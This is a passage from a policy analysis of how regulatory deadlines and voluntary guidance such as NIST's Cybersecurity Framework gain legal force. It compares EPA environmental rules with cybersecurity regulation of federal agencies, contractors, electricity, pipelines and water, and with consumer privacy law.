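The most important factor was what would happen if EPA did not act. Coal ash would stay exempt, so delay favoured the companies that opposed regulation. Untreated hazardous waste faced a ban, so delay hurt the companies that produced it. Delay also favoured opponents of mercury regulation until December 2000, when an EPA finding put power plants on the list of sources the agency had a legal duty to regulate. EPA could escape that duty only through a difficult procedure, so a hostile administration could delay the mercury rule but not abandon it.

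The right to sue over delay also mattered. The Clean Air Act and the 1976 waste act both let private citizens sue EPA for failing to carry out a duty that leaves it no discretion. Such suits determined how fast EPA moved at several points in the mercury and coal ash cases. People outside government normally cannot sue when the Pentagon is late with a report to Congress, such as the one from its AI steering committee.

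But a lawsuit does little without a clear duty to enforce. After 2000, EPA was on record as saying that coal ash needed national standards, but it had no deadline for writing them. Environmental groups eventually relied on a general requirement to review waste regulations every three years. *Testimony of Abigail Dillen* describes the agency's record on coal ash as "an extraordinary and egregious history of agency delay". Dillen worked for Earthjustice, which brings such cases, but the dates support her description. Even a successful suit only produces a schedule, and the agency still decides how strict the rule will be.

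EPA's existing powers differed too. It had been able to regulate hazardous waste since 1976, so in 1984 Congress mainly needed to speed the agency up. With mercury, EPA could use the toxic-pollutant programme only if it first made a finding in favour of doing so, which left that finding open to attack. Between 2000 and 2023 the agency ruled six times on whether to regulate, four times in favour and twice against.

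EPA's authority was weakest over coal ash. In 2009 EPA officials said that ordinary-waste rules would protect the public well enough, but that the agency had no authority to issue them. EPA later decided that it did have the authority, but its 2015 rule left enforcement to states and private lawsuits. Congress did not give EPA its own enforcement power until December 2016. The years of study had not fixed this gap, because the 1980 amendment had required EPA to study whether ash was dangerous, not whether the agency had the legal tools to control it.

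All three cases come from one agency, and the hazardous-waste programme had every factor in its favour, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. The mercury case is the best evidence that the default matters, because EPA's position changed partway through while the industry and the pollutant stayed the same.

### The objection that deadlines produce poor rules

Agencies often need time to collect data, and a deadline may lead them to issue rules that are careless or easy to overturn in court. Drug approvals provide some evidence for this. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the Food and Drug Administration approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed some of the data, and corrections weakened the finding but did not eliminate it.

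EPA also signed the last main hazardous-waste rule on the day of its deadline, and in 1992 the D.C. Circuit rejected part of it because the required treatment did not deal with all the toxic chemicals in some wastes. EPA had to rework the standards while catching up on the newly listed wastes. Congress can make mistakes too when it writes technical details into a statute, and these are hard to correct because only Congress can change the statute. A law review article, *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, observes that parts of the 1984 law read more like agency regulations than legislation.

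But rules that took longer did no better in court. EPA issued its first mercury rule fifteen years after the 1990 mandate, and the D.C. Circuit threw it out. The replacement came seven years later, in 2012, and lost at the Supreme Court on the question of cost. The coal ash rule came 34 years after its mandate, and the D.C. Circuit found parts of it too weak.

Delay also causes harm that doesn't show up in a court ruling. By 2022, the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, reported that 91 percent of regulated coal plants were contaminating groundwater. EPA fixed its hazardous-waste standards within a few years, but cleaning up polluted groundwater can take decades.

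The objection is a better argument for realistic deadlines than for no deadlines. When EPA wrote treatment standards under the 1984 law, it met the deadlines of two years or more, which the hammer backed, and missed the six-month deadlines, which it did not. The FRONTIER Act, one of the AI bills in Congress, would allow 180 days, or about six months, for some of its rules.

The default also has to be something Congress is willing to let happen. In 1970 it ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. The companies said they could not do it in time, and EPA and Congress repeatedly postponed the deadlines, in some cases into the 1980s. Shutting down car production was never a credible threat, whereas the landfill ban was credible because companies could treat or burn much of their waste instead, though at a higher price.

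## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and how voluntary guidance gains legal force

Congress did not require anyone to turn NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing the risk of cyberattacks, into regulation. But since NIST published it in 2014, officials and legislators have given legal force to parts of it, or to closely related NIST documents. They have done this in several ways, which differ in whom they apply to and in what an organisation loses by ignoring the text.

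### From a failed bill to a voluntary framework

In February 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins introduced a Cybersecurity Act that would have let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set mandatory security requirements for the most critical private infrastructure. The US Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. In July the sponsors replaced the mandate with a voluntary security programme that would have given participating companies some protection from lawsuits. According to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record, the Chamber opposed that version too. Next TV's *Senate Cybersecurity Bill Fails to Make It to Floor Vote* reported that an August motion to end debate received 52 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. A second attempt in November also fell short, 51 to 47.

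Congress had ample information. Before the November vote, Lieberman cited 71 hearings on cybersecurity in that Congress alone, along with 60 government reports totaling 2,624 pages (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*). He said he had dropped the mandatory requirements reluctantly, because he feared a race to the bottom in which some companies saved money by skimping on security. He also predicted that the president would issue an executive order if the bill failed, and that the order could not protect companies from lawsuits.

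In February 2013, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which directed NIST to develop a framework with industry, using existing voluntary standards as far as possible. NIST published version 1.0 a year later. The order also required the agencies that regulate critical infrastructure to review whether their cybersecurity rules were adequate, and to propose action if they were not. This requirement was the closest the Framework came to a forcing clause, but agencies could satisfy it by deciding that no action was needed. In May 2014, the White House announced that existing rules, combined with voluntary partnerships, were enough.

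The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act followed that December. It kept the standards voluntary and barred federal, state and local agencies from regulating companies using information the companies had given NIST for this work. It also ordered GAO to keep reviewing the Framework.

The mandatory bill had collapsed before NIST started writing the Framework, so the Framework did not replace it. The case that the Framework substituted for binding rules is stronger for May 2014, when officials cited voluntary work as a reason not to write new ones. But after two failed votes on a voluntary bill, it is hard to believe that Congress would have passed a binding one in the next few years.

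### What the Framework contains and leaves out

The Framework's core lists security outcomes under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 1.1 (2018) divides these into 23 categories and 108 subcategories. Version 2.0 (February 2024) added a sixth function, govern, which covers how an organisation's leaders set priorities and assign responsibility. NIST also widened the intended audience from critical infrastructure to organisations of every kind.

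An organisation using the Framework describes its current security in a "current profile" and its desired security in a "target profile", then plans how to close the gap. It can also place itself in one of four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", according to how formal its risk management is. NIST encourages organisations to move up a tier only when the benefit justifies the cost.

In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, the law professor Bryan Choi traces one subcategory to show how open-ended the framework's content is. Under this subcategory, an organisation should either fix newly discovered vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. For more detail, NIST refers the reader to three controls in another of its publications, under which the organisation defines the metrics it monitors and decides how often to review its risk assessment and how quickly to fix vulnerabilities.

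The Framework has no minimum requirements, and an organisation can leave any subcategory out of its target. It also has no common measure that would let an insurer, a customer or a court compare two companies. NIST resists the idea that an organisation can be "compliant" with the Framework.

Before the framework, NIST had developed a similar method of risk management for federal agencies under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which required agencies to protect their own systems. NIST in effect offered industry a looser version of that method, and the government later adopted the framework for its own use.

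### Audits and budgets

FISMA requires each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to evaluate the agency's security programme every year. In 2016, as Liu describes, DHS and the White House budget office (OMB) regrouped the evaluation questions under the Framework's five functions. The change required no new statute or executive order. It also required no new staff, because agencies already had security officials and a yearly audit. Inspectors general now rate each function on a five-level scale and generally treat level four as effective.

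President Trump made the duty explicit in May 2017 with Executive Order 13800, which ordered agency heads to use the Framework. Each had 90 days to send DHS and OMB a report on the risks the agency had reduced or accepted and its plan for implementing the Framework. The order also covers any successor document, so the duty carried over to version 2.0.

Liu argues that budget review made the order effective, because OMB could flag or cut the technology budget of an agency that performed badly. This is plausible, but Liu gives no example of an agency that lost funding. The early results were also poor. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), OMB and DHS determined in May 2018 that 71 of the 96 agencies they assessed were at risk or high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the Framework.

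The order also changed less than it might seem, because agencies already had to follow NIST's mandatory federal standards under FISMA. The Framework mostly gave them a common way to organise their security work and explain it to non-specialists.

### Contracts and purchasing

The Pentagon used a different NIST document to impose stricter duties on its contractors. Special Publication 800-171, first published in 2015, covers companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The version behind most current defence contracts has 110 requirements, such as limiting who can log in and encrypting certain data. A standard contract clause made them binding, and contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement them. The Pentagon's scoring method starts at 110 and subtracts points for each unmet requirement, and a score can fall well below zero.

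At first, contractors mostly assessed themselves. GAO reports that about 95 percent of relevant contracts contained the clause in 2020, but this only shows that the Pentagon had written the requirement into them. A year earlier, the department's inspector general had found that the Pentagon did not consistently track whether contractors were meeting it.

A voluntary document became the basis of a fraud case against one contractor, MORSECORP of Massachusetts. The company reported a score of 104 in 2021, but an outside consultant later put the score at minus 142. MORSECORP did not correct its report until after a government subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who deceive the government to obtain money.

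The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme is meant to catch such gaps before the Pentagon awards a contract. The Pentagon launched it in 2020, simplified it after contractors complained about the cost, and began writing it into contracts in November 2025. Contractors that handle the least sensitive information can still assess themselves. Many of those with more sensitive information need a certificate from an outside assessor, and the Pentagon scheduled a wider rollout of that requirement for November 2026. Independent checks arrived about ten years after NIST published the requirements.

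Congress used the government's buying power in the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, which covers connected devices such as cameras and sensors. Seven months earlier, NIST had published voluntary guidance for manufacturers on the security features such devices should have. The act required NIST to write standards for the devices that agencies use. From December 2022, it barred agencies from buying a device that would prevent them from meeting those standards, unless the agency's chief information officer grants a waiver. The act does not restrict sales to other buyers.

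The government can also take away the legal force it has given to voluntary guidance. In 2022 NIST published a Secure Software Development Framework, and OMB told agencies to use only software whose makers had attested that they followed NIST's practices. OMB withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and let agencies decide what to ask of suppliers. The defence certification programme is somewhat harder to undo, because the Pentagon created it through formal regulations that take longer to repeal.

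### State safe harbours

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives companies some of the protection from lawsuits that the failed 2012 Senate bill would have provided. A company can use the Act's defence if it has and follows a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Three of the six general frameworks on Ohio's list are NIST's.

For example, suppose two Ohio retailers each hold the Social Security numbers of 50,000 customers. A hacker steals both sets of records through the same software flaw, 20 days after the software's maker released a fix. Neither retailer had installed it. Customers sue both for negligence in an Ohio court.

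The first retailer has a written programme based on the Framework. Its policy gives staff 30 days to install urgent fixes, and they normally meet the deadline, according to its records. The retailer can raise the Act's affirmative defence, but it has to prove that it qualifies. The court would consider the retailer's size and resources and the sensitivity of the data. If the court accepts the defence, the negligence claim fails, even if the theft harmed customers.

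The second retailer has no written programme and cannot use the defence. But it has not broken the Act, because legislators expressly said that the Act does not create a minimum security standard. The customers still have to prove that the retailer's security was unreasonable and that this caused their losses, as they would have before 2018. The retailer might win if the court thinks 20 days was a reasonable time to wait.

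If the first retailer's staff routinely ignored the 30-day policy, the defence would probably fail, because a company has to comply with its own programme. If the policy instead allowed 180 days, the outcome would be much harder to predict. The Framework sets no time limit for fixing vulnerabilities, so the court would have to decide for itself whether six months was reasonable, which is very close to the question it would face without a safe harbour.

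Even a successful defence covers only negligence and similar claims, so customers could still sue for breach of contract and federal regulators could still investigate. The defence also depends on disputed facts, so a company may have to pay for much of a lawsuit before it learns whether it is protected.

Other states have copied the idea. Utah and Iowa offer a similar defence, whereas the laws in Connecticut and Texas only block punitive damages. The Texas law, passed in 2025, covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Florida's governor vetoed a safe harbour bill in 2024. Reported court decisions that apply these defences seem to be very rare, so it is unclear how much protection companies have gained.

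### Regulators and courts

A regulator can use a voluntary framework without making it compulsory. A federal law of January 2021 requires the Department of Health and Human Services, when it sets fines for breaches of health data rules, to consider whether a healthcare organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. The Framework counts as one of these practices. An organisation that uses it may receive a smaller fine, but the department cannot increase a fine because an organisation does not use it.

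New York's financial regulator went further in 2017. It requires banks, insurers and other companies it licenses to maintain a security programme, and the programme's required functions follow the Framework's five almost exactly. The rule adds specific duties that the Framework lacks, such as reporting certain incidents within 72 hours. This is probably the clearest case in which the Framework was a precursor to a binding rule on private companies. But the regulator already licensed and examined these companies and could act without new legislation.

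The Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, has been more cautious. In 2016 its staff wrote that the Framework was consistent with the agency's approach to data security, but that there was no such thing as complying with it.

That ambiguity matters in court. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, the software company at the centre of a major Russian hacking campaign, partly because its website said it followed the Framework although internal assessments had found serious gaps. SolarWinds answered that following the Framework meant assessing itself against it, which a company could do and still score badly. In 2024 a judge allowed fraud claims over the website's security statement to proceed because of what it said about passwords and access controls, without needing to settle the argument about the Framework. The agency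 dropped the case in November 2025.

In ordinary negligence cases, industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. US courts have followed this principle since at least 1932, when a federal appeals court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Customers suing over a data breach often list the parts of the Framework they think the company neglected, and companies cite it in their own defence. Most of these cases settle or end before trial, so courts have said little about what the Framework requires. Legislators may have done more to connect it with reasonable care. Choi cites a 2023 study by Scott Shackelford and colleagues which found that state laws on "reasonable" cybersecurity were converging on some combination of the Framework and a list of controls from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit.

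### GAO's attempts to measure adoption

GAO's reviews under the 2014 act form an unusually long official record of a voluntary framework and show how hard it was for the government to learn whether anyone used it. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that the nine agencies responsible for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had not measured adoption in any sector. All 12 organisations that GAO interviewed for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) used at least part of the Framework and reported some benefit. But GAO had selected those organisations, and the responsible agencies still had no figures on improvements across their sectors.

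By November 2021 agencies had determined adoption in three sectors, had taken first steps in four, and had done nothing to measure it in the other nine. Even the three successes are weaker than they sound:

- For the defence industry, the Pentagon counted contracts containing the clause on SP 800-171, which it had mapped to the Framework.
- For government facilities, officials used the reports that agencies had to file under Executive Order 13800.
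- For water, EPA assessed utilities that had volunteered for help, and found that 146 of the 264 eligible utilities had adopted the Framework. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems.

The first two figures existed only because of existing government requirements. The agencies that relied on voluntary replies did much worse. DHS surveyed small and medium-sized businesses in 2019 and received 100 responses from sectors that each contain thousands of companies. The Department of Agriculture asked about 350 representatives of the food sector and did not get enough replies to use. The Treasury told GAO that it had no authority to make financial companies answer, and GAO's recommendation to it was still open in April 2025.

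Some agencies later did better. Hospitals that answered a survey reported adopting about 71 percent of the Framework. The 146 water utilities increased the share of listed activities they carried out from 38 percent to 50 percent after two follow-up assessments. These results are encouraging for the organisations that took part, but volunteers are probably more interested in security than other organisations. Nobody compared them with similar organisations that did not use the Framework, so it is unclear how much of the improvement it caused.

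GAO's tracking can also overstate progress. After several attempts to collect data, the Department of Agriculture concluded in January 2025 that adoption in the food sector was unknown because companies had little information and were unwilling to share it. GAO then marked its recommendation to the department as implemented because the department had tried to develop methods and now understood the limits of its data.

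The same problem has recurred with ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) called the adoption of NIST's recommended defences "largely unknown" in the four sectors it examined. The Transportation Department disagreed with a recommendation to determine the extent of adoption, arguing that a survey would capture only one moment and that the department could not verify companies' answers. GAO replied that even limited information would give the department a starting point. As of January 2026, the department had not acted on the recommendation.

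### Can anyone fail the Framework?

Choi's main criticism is that NIST's recent software frameworks do not do what standards ordinarily do, which is to make practice uniform or at least separate good practice from bad. Almost any company can claim to use the Framework without changing what it does, because companies choose their own targets. Two companies that place themselves in tier one may have very different security. Choi therefore thinks it makes little sense for legislators to treat use of the Framework as proof of reasonable care, as Ohio does.

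Choi's explanation begins in 1965, when Congress told NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform computing standards for the federal government. NIST published 27 in the first decade and 97 in the second. A 1976 guideline gave detailed instructions for documenting software, but six years later NIST admitted that many software users had never heard of it. A 1983 guideline on testing recommended writing a full plan before any code. Projects planned entirely in advance tended to run late and over budget, and commercial companies that ignored the government's advice produced cheaper and better software. NIST eventually withdrew nearly all of its computing standards except those on encryption and information security.

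Encryption was different because an algorithm does one well-defined job, and experts can test how strong and fast it is. In 2001, after an open competition, NIST adopted an encryption standard that companies around the world now use. Choi concludes that NIST's frameworks are vague because experts do not agree on how to measure good software, and that a new agency would have the same problem.

The strongest defense of the Framework's flexibility is that it led companies to accept the Framework. By October 2021 people had downloaded it about 1.6 million times. In 2022 the Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed even the bill for voluntary standards ten years earlier, told NIST that much of the business community supported the Framework. A flexible document can also get companies used to assessing risk, so that a government can demand more of them later. GAO concluded in 2015 that the Framework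 met the statutory requirement to be "performance-based", though Choi finds no performance measures in it.

Choi takes the argument about later demands seriously but points out that NIST has not used its revisions to add objective measures. This objection is fair, because companies still set their own targets under version 2.0, released ten years after the first. Downloads are also poor evidence of adoption, since a company can download a document and never use it.

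However, Choi's criticism seems to apply more to the Framework itself than to what others have built on it. When officials wanted a test that an organisation could fail, they supplied one. Inspectors general have a five-level scale, and the Pentagon has a points system. The revised SP 800-171 leaves blanks for contractors to fill in, such as how often to review accounts, and in April 2025 the Pentagon published its own values for them in preparation for using the revision. Ohio supplied no test beyond the word "reasonably", so judges will have to work one out. Anyone who writes NIST's similarly flexible AI Risk Management Framework into law will also have to choose between supplying a test and leaving it to judges.

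Stricter tests also have drawbacks. Choi cites Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, who has warned that organisations can game measurable targets or focus on them and neglect the real goal. Critics similarly said that FISMA had turned agency security into paperwork. A company can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with whether a hacker could get in.

### Whom the rules bind today

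| Route | Whom it reaches | What happens to those who ignore the text |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general audits (2016) | Federal agencies | A poor rating |
| Executive Order 13800 (2017) | Federal agencies | Criticism from OMB and possible budget cuts |
| Defence contract clause (2017) and certification (2025) | Defence contractors with sensitive information | Loss of contracts, and possible fraud claims if they misreport |
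| Internet of Things Act (2020) | Agencies that buy connected devices | They may not buy the device without a waiver |
| State safe harbours (from 2018) | Companies that choose to use them | No special defence in a lawsuit |
| Regulators and courts | Mainly companies that regulators already supervise | Possibly a larger fine or a weaker case |

The compulsory duties in the first four rows all apply to federal agencies or to companies that want the government's business, which fits Liu's point about executive control. New York's rule for financial companies is an exception, but the regulator there also had power over the companies before the Framework existed. For other private companies, the Framework has mostly created incentives to follow it.

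Private infrastructure is still subject to cybersecurity rules. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) identified 117 federal regulations, from 37 agencies, that put cybersecurity requirements on private organisations in nine of the 16 sectors. Several of the strictest, including those for pipelines and electricity, grew out of other standards or followed serious incidents. The count overstates coverage because it includes rules for government contractors and regulations in which cybersecurity is a minor part. Some companies face many overlapping rules, and financial companies may have to comply with several of 15 regulations on reporting incidents. The broader reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022 was still pending in July.

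Federal policy is moving towards simplifying these rules. GAO reports that the national cyber strategy of March 2026 made consistent regulation and lower compliance costs a priority. Elsewhere the government still relies on partnerships. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that these often depend on whether private owners are willing and able to take part. A food company with no government contracts can ignore the Framework without breaking federal law, and does not have to tell the Department of Agriculture whether it uses it.

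## Electricity, pipelines, water and consumer privacy compared

The Cybersecurity Framework spread mainly through the government's own audits, contracts and existing regulators. Voluntary guidance has had different results in four other areas, where the question was whether to bind private companies directly. Electric utilities followed voluntary standards for 39 years before those standards carried federal penalties. The first binding cybersecurity requirements for pipeline operators came 20 days after a ransomware attack. Water utilities still have no federal minimum standard for cybersecurity, and Congress has never passed a general consumer privacy law.

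### Electricity

On November 9, 1965, a blackout cut off power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A 1967 bill in Congress would have given the federal power regulator authority over grid reliability, but it did not pass. In 1968 the utilities set up their own council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write operating standards that members followed voluntarily.

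New York City lost power in July 1977, and this time Congress ordered a study. A 1978 energy law required the Department of Energy to examine reliability and allowed it to recommend standards to the industry, but gave no one the power to enforce them.

Voluntary standards worked fairly well while most utilities were regional monopolies. A utility could pass the cost of trimming trees or training operators on to its customers, and its neighbours could press it to comply if it neglected the standards. In the 1990s federal policy opened the wholesale power market to competition, so a utility that spent money on reliability could lose business to one that did not. Two large blackouts hit the western states in the summer of 1996. An industry panel in 1997 and a Department of Energy task force in 1998 both concluded that the standards had to become mandatory and that an industry body should write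 them under federal supervision. NERC itself asked Congress for the change. The Senate passed a reliability bill in June 2000, but the House did not.

On August 14, 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Operators did not realise that high-voltage lines were sagging into trees the company had allowed to grow too tall. The outage spread and left some 50 million people without power in eight states and Ontario. A US-Canadian task force reported in April 2004 that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's standards, but nobody could fine the company for doing so. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

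The House and Senate had both passed energy bills with reliability provisions before the blackout. But the combined bill stalled in the Senate that November, largely over legal protection for the makers of a petrol additive, and the provisions did not become law until the Energy Policy Act of August 2005.

Under that act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one organisation to write the standards, and in 2006 it chose NERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a subject, but cannot write the text itself. In March 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted. They became enforceable that June, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before.

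Later rules came faster. In April 2013 gunmen fired on a substation in Metcalf, California, and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard within 90 days, and FERC approved the standard that November. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), FERC approved a revised version with ten requirements in September 2026, and utilities have until October 2028 to comply.

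### Pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has had power over the security of all transport, including pipelines, since 2001. *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (Parfomak and Jaikaran, 2021) notes that TSA relied on voluntary guidance for most of the next two decades. In 2007 Congress told TSA to regulate pipelines if it found regulation appropriate. This resembles the "appropriate and necessary" test for mercury from power plants, but Congress required no study and set no deadline for the pipeline decision, so TSA never had to make one. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security* reported in 2019 that TSA had issued no such regulations, and that the industry thought them unnecessary because operators already followed the guidelines.

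There were reasons to doubt this. In December 2011 hackers began a campaign against US gas pipeline operators, which the government attributed to the Chinese state in 2021. In 2018 Richard Glick, a FERC commissioner, pointed out that the electric grid had mandatory cybersecurity rules while pipelines had only guidelines. Bracewell's *Pipeline Security and Cybersecurity* quotes him as saying that the damage could be significant "if you just have one weak link".

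GAO examined TSA's programme in December 2018. The branch that oversaw the security of 2.7 million miles of pipeline had 14 staff in fiscal 2012 and 2013 and one in 2014. GAO later testified that it had six from 2015 to 2018. TSA reviewed companies' security and made recommendations, but for five years it had not tracked whether companies acted on them. It had last updated its method for ranking pipelines by risk in 2014, using 2010 data on how much fuel each pipeline carried.

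The guidelines left operators to decide which of their facilities were critical, and operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had identified none. GAO thought unclear definitions were partly to blame. TSA accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations and gave GAO clearer definitions in December 2020. It finished a workforce plan in May 2021, the month of the Colonial attack. According to the plan, TSA needed 41 percent more staff for pipeline security and lacked people with cybersecurity qualifications.

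Colonial Pipeline carries petrol and other fuels to the East Coast. When the company found ransomware in its business computers, it disconnected them from the systems that run the pipeline, in case the attack spread. That shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for a week, and drivers queued for petrol across the region.

TSA issued its first mandatory directive on May 28, 2021, 20 days after the date it gives for the attack. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) required the operators it had designated as critical to do three things:

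- appoint a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour;
- report cyber incidents within 12 hours of identifying them;
- compare their practices with the cybersecurity section of TSA's voluntary guidelines, and report any gaps and a schedule for fixing them within 30 days.

TSA issued the directive under a provision of the 2001 act that requires it to skip public notice and comment, and any cost-benefit analysis, if it decides that transport security needs a rule immediately. A second directive in July was much more demanding and prescribed specific security measures. The Record reports that operators objected and that TSA had to revise it to give them more flexibility. Public comment might have exposed the same problems before the measures took effect. By skipping it, TSA acted sooner but then spent a year arguing over the text.

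Emergency directives also have to be renewed. Each one lapses after 90 days unless a government board ratifies it, and TSA has reissued the pipeline directives every year. DHS (2025) records the board's approval of the 2024 versions, and TSA (2026) was still collecting information under the second series in January.

A permanent rule has taken much longer. TSA sought early comments in 2022 and published its proposed rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), in November 2024. The rule would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, including 115 pipeline systems and facilities. Most of them would need a TSA-approved cybersecurity programme with yearly evaluations and independent assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) says that TSA had not finalised the rule by June 2026, and that President Trump's order to reduce regulation might delay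 or narrow it.

Industry opinion shifted after the attack. In 2021 the board of the American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, passed a resolution supporting "reasonable cybersecurity regulations", as Denbow (2024) told a House hearing on the association's behalf. The association could still oppose particular rules, but it no longer argued that guidelines were enough.

### Water

After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed a law in 2002 that for the first time required water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their security vulnerabilities and send the results to EPA. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 replaced this with a broader duty. The same utilities must assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, write an emergency plan and repeat the process every five years. They must certify to EPA that they have done this but need not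 submit the assessment, so EPA receives less information than it did under the 2002 law.

Utilities are legally required to assess their systems, but they do not have to fix the problems they find. Many have not even done the assessments properly. In May 2024 EPA said that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of the 2018 law, and that some had never changed default passwords.

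In February 2021 an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, jump to more than 100 times its normal level. The operator reversed the change before it could affect the water. Officials blamed a hacker, though a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake.

EPA tried to act under its existing powers. States inspect public water systems every few years in sanitary surveys and can order a utility to correct serious deficiencies. In a March 2023 memorandum, EPA told states to include cybersecurity in these surveys. EPA reasoned that the regulations already required inspectors to look at a system's equipment and operation, and that both now depended on computers.

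Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked a federal appeals court to strike the memorandum down, and two national associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that EPA had created a new requirement without the notice and comment required by law. They also pointed to the 2018 act, in which Congress had chosen self-assessment for cybersecurity and exempted small systems. The court suspended the memorandum in July 2023 and EPA withdrew it that October, so no court decided whether EPA's reading was correct.

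Congress probably did not intend the 2018 act to limit EPA in this way. But once Congress sets a light requirement, opponents can cite it as evidence that Congress did not want a heavier one. Guidance that an agency issues on its own gives them weaker support for that argument.

Six weeks after the withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run the station by hand. In the summer of 2026, water utilities in at least seven states reported cyber incidents, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026). Starks's *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* also describes two competing bills in Congress. One would give EPA direct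 authority over water cybersecurity, and the other would create a standards body led by the water sector and modeled on NERC.

The White House prefers partnerships for now. In September it presented a cybersecurity partnership for water utilities in Texas as a national blueprint (Geller 2026, *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*). The American Water Works Association, one of the two groups that fought EPA's memorandum, supports the sector-led body. The association therefore objected less to binding standards than to who would write them and how.

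### Consumer privacy

In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed a code of fair information practices, and the Privacy Act of 1974 applied the code's main ideas to federal agencies. Legislators dropped proposals to cover private companies and instead created a commission to study the question. The commission reported in 1977, but Congress acted on few of its proposals for business.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) returned to the subject in the 1990s and at first encouraged companies to regulate themselves. For a June 1998 report to Congress, its staff examined more than 1,400 websites. At least 85 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent of a random sample of commercial sites gave any notice of what they did with it. Among sites aimed at children, 89 percent collected personal information from children, and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control.

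The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data and gave companies more time on everything else. Four months later, that October, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting information from a child under 13. The FTC's rules took effect in April 2000.

In May 2000 the FTC reported that 88 percent of sites in its random sample posted some privacy statement, but only 20 percent at least partly met all four standards it had been promoting: notice, choice, access and security. The commissioners voted three to two to recommend a general privacy law. A new chairman, Timothy Muris, took office in 2001 and said in October that the agency would put its effort into enforcing existing laws. Congress did not pass a general privacy law.

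The 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights was a second attempt. It set out seven principles for industry and consumer groups to turn into codes of conduct. Their talks produced a code for mobile apps in 2013, but privacy groups walked out of talks on facial recognition in 2015. Liu recounts that industry attacked that year's draft bill as a burden on innovation, while consumer advocates said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. Opposition from both sides left the draft without a natural sponsor.

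Health privacy took another course because a 1996 law gave Congress three years to legislate on the privacy of health records and directed the Department of Health and Human Services to write regulations if Congress did not. Legislators could not agree on a text and missed the August 1999 deadline, and the department issued its rule in December 2000.

California passed the first general privacy law in 2018, under similar pressure. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the November ballot and offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a comparable law by June 28. The legislature did so that day, without a dissenting vote. Technology companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the ballot measure, partly because legislators would have found a voter-approved law harder to amend. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political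 consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, had broken in March and helped the campaign. At least 18 other states have since passed general privacy laws.

After states passed their own laws, many large companies began to ask for a federal law that would replace them. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but it never reached the floor, partly because California's representatives did not want to lose their state's protections.

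The FTC has used its power over unfair or deceptive practices to sue companies, including some that broke their own privacy promises. *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, counts dozens of cases over 20 years. Many ended in orders requiring the company to set up a privacy or security programme and submit to outside audits. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company publishes it, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise little. NTIA recommended that federal AI policy not rely entirely on voluntary practice.

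### Incident reporting across all sectors

The Colonial attack also exposed a gap that no single sector's regulator could fill. Outside a few regulated industries, companies that ran critical infrastructure did not have to tell the government when hackers broke in. A 2015 law had encouraged them to share information about threats by protecting those that did from lawsuits.

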